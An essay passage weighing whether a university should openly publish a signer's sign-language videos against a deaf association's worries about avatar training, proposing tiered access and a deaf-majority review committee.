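She has a good case. The face and the work are hers, and she may not belong to the association. Hearing people have a long history of deciding what is good for deaf people, and she doesn't want a committee to do the same. Withholding the videos may do little to stop the avatars, since companies can train on footage of hearing interpreters instead, which could produce worse avatars. A deaf developer who wanted to make a learning game would lose a free source of fluent signing.

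The association can reply that Ines's consent covers only the risks to her, not the risks to interpreters who lose work or patients who get an avatar instead of an interpreter. Once a good dataset is free, companies also have less reason to negotiate with deaf people about quality or jobs, much as one worker who accepts low pay weakens her colleagues' position. This argument is strongest for a small language, where 40 signers might supply most of the available data. It's weaker for ASL, which already has several public datasets.

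The association's argument justifies giving it a say over the university's dataset, but not over Ines. If she has kept the rights to her videos, she should be free to post them on her own website, whatever the association thinks. The university has no duty to publish them for her. The association's approval shouldn't allow the university to publish recordings of a signer who has refused.

A middle course is to set different rules for different recordings and uses. The university could publish single signs openly, because they reveal little about a person's life and are useful for dictionaries and games. Anyone who wanted the conversations would apply to a committee that had a deaf majority and included people from the association, contributors, and signers from different regions and ethnic groups. Anyone making an avatar would need the committee's approval and separate permission from the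 signer it resembled. Ines would get the open release of her 500 signs, and the association would have a say over the use it fears most.

Māori principles of data governance support this kind of arrangement. *Respectful Handling of Data*, a page from the university course BIOSCI 738, lists among them free, prior and informed consent, and stronger governance to balance less defined consent. On that view, if a contributor agrees to uses nobody can yet list, someone should review those uses on her behalf.

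The committee would also need limits, since its members could otherwise block rivals' projects or never reply. The university could require a decision with written reasons within 30 days, and let applicants ask again after two years. It should also pay the members. Sharing one standing committee among several projects could reduce co-creation fatigue. Ten projects that each consult 20 people in two two-hour sessions take up 800 hours of deaf people's time a year, while nine members who meet six times for three hours take up 162. Fewer people would have a say, however, so members should serve fixed terms and report to the wider community in sign language.

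All this is easier to agree on before filming. In *Language Dataset Documentation Design*, McMillan-Major (2023) drew on ethical guidelines and licences from deaf and Indigenous communities to develop a toolkit that helps researchers and communities discuss these questions. If the university waits until the videos are ready, Ines will already have done the work and the association can only object. If they still disagree then, the university should hold back only the disputed recordings, because it can publish them later but can't recall them once they are out.
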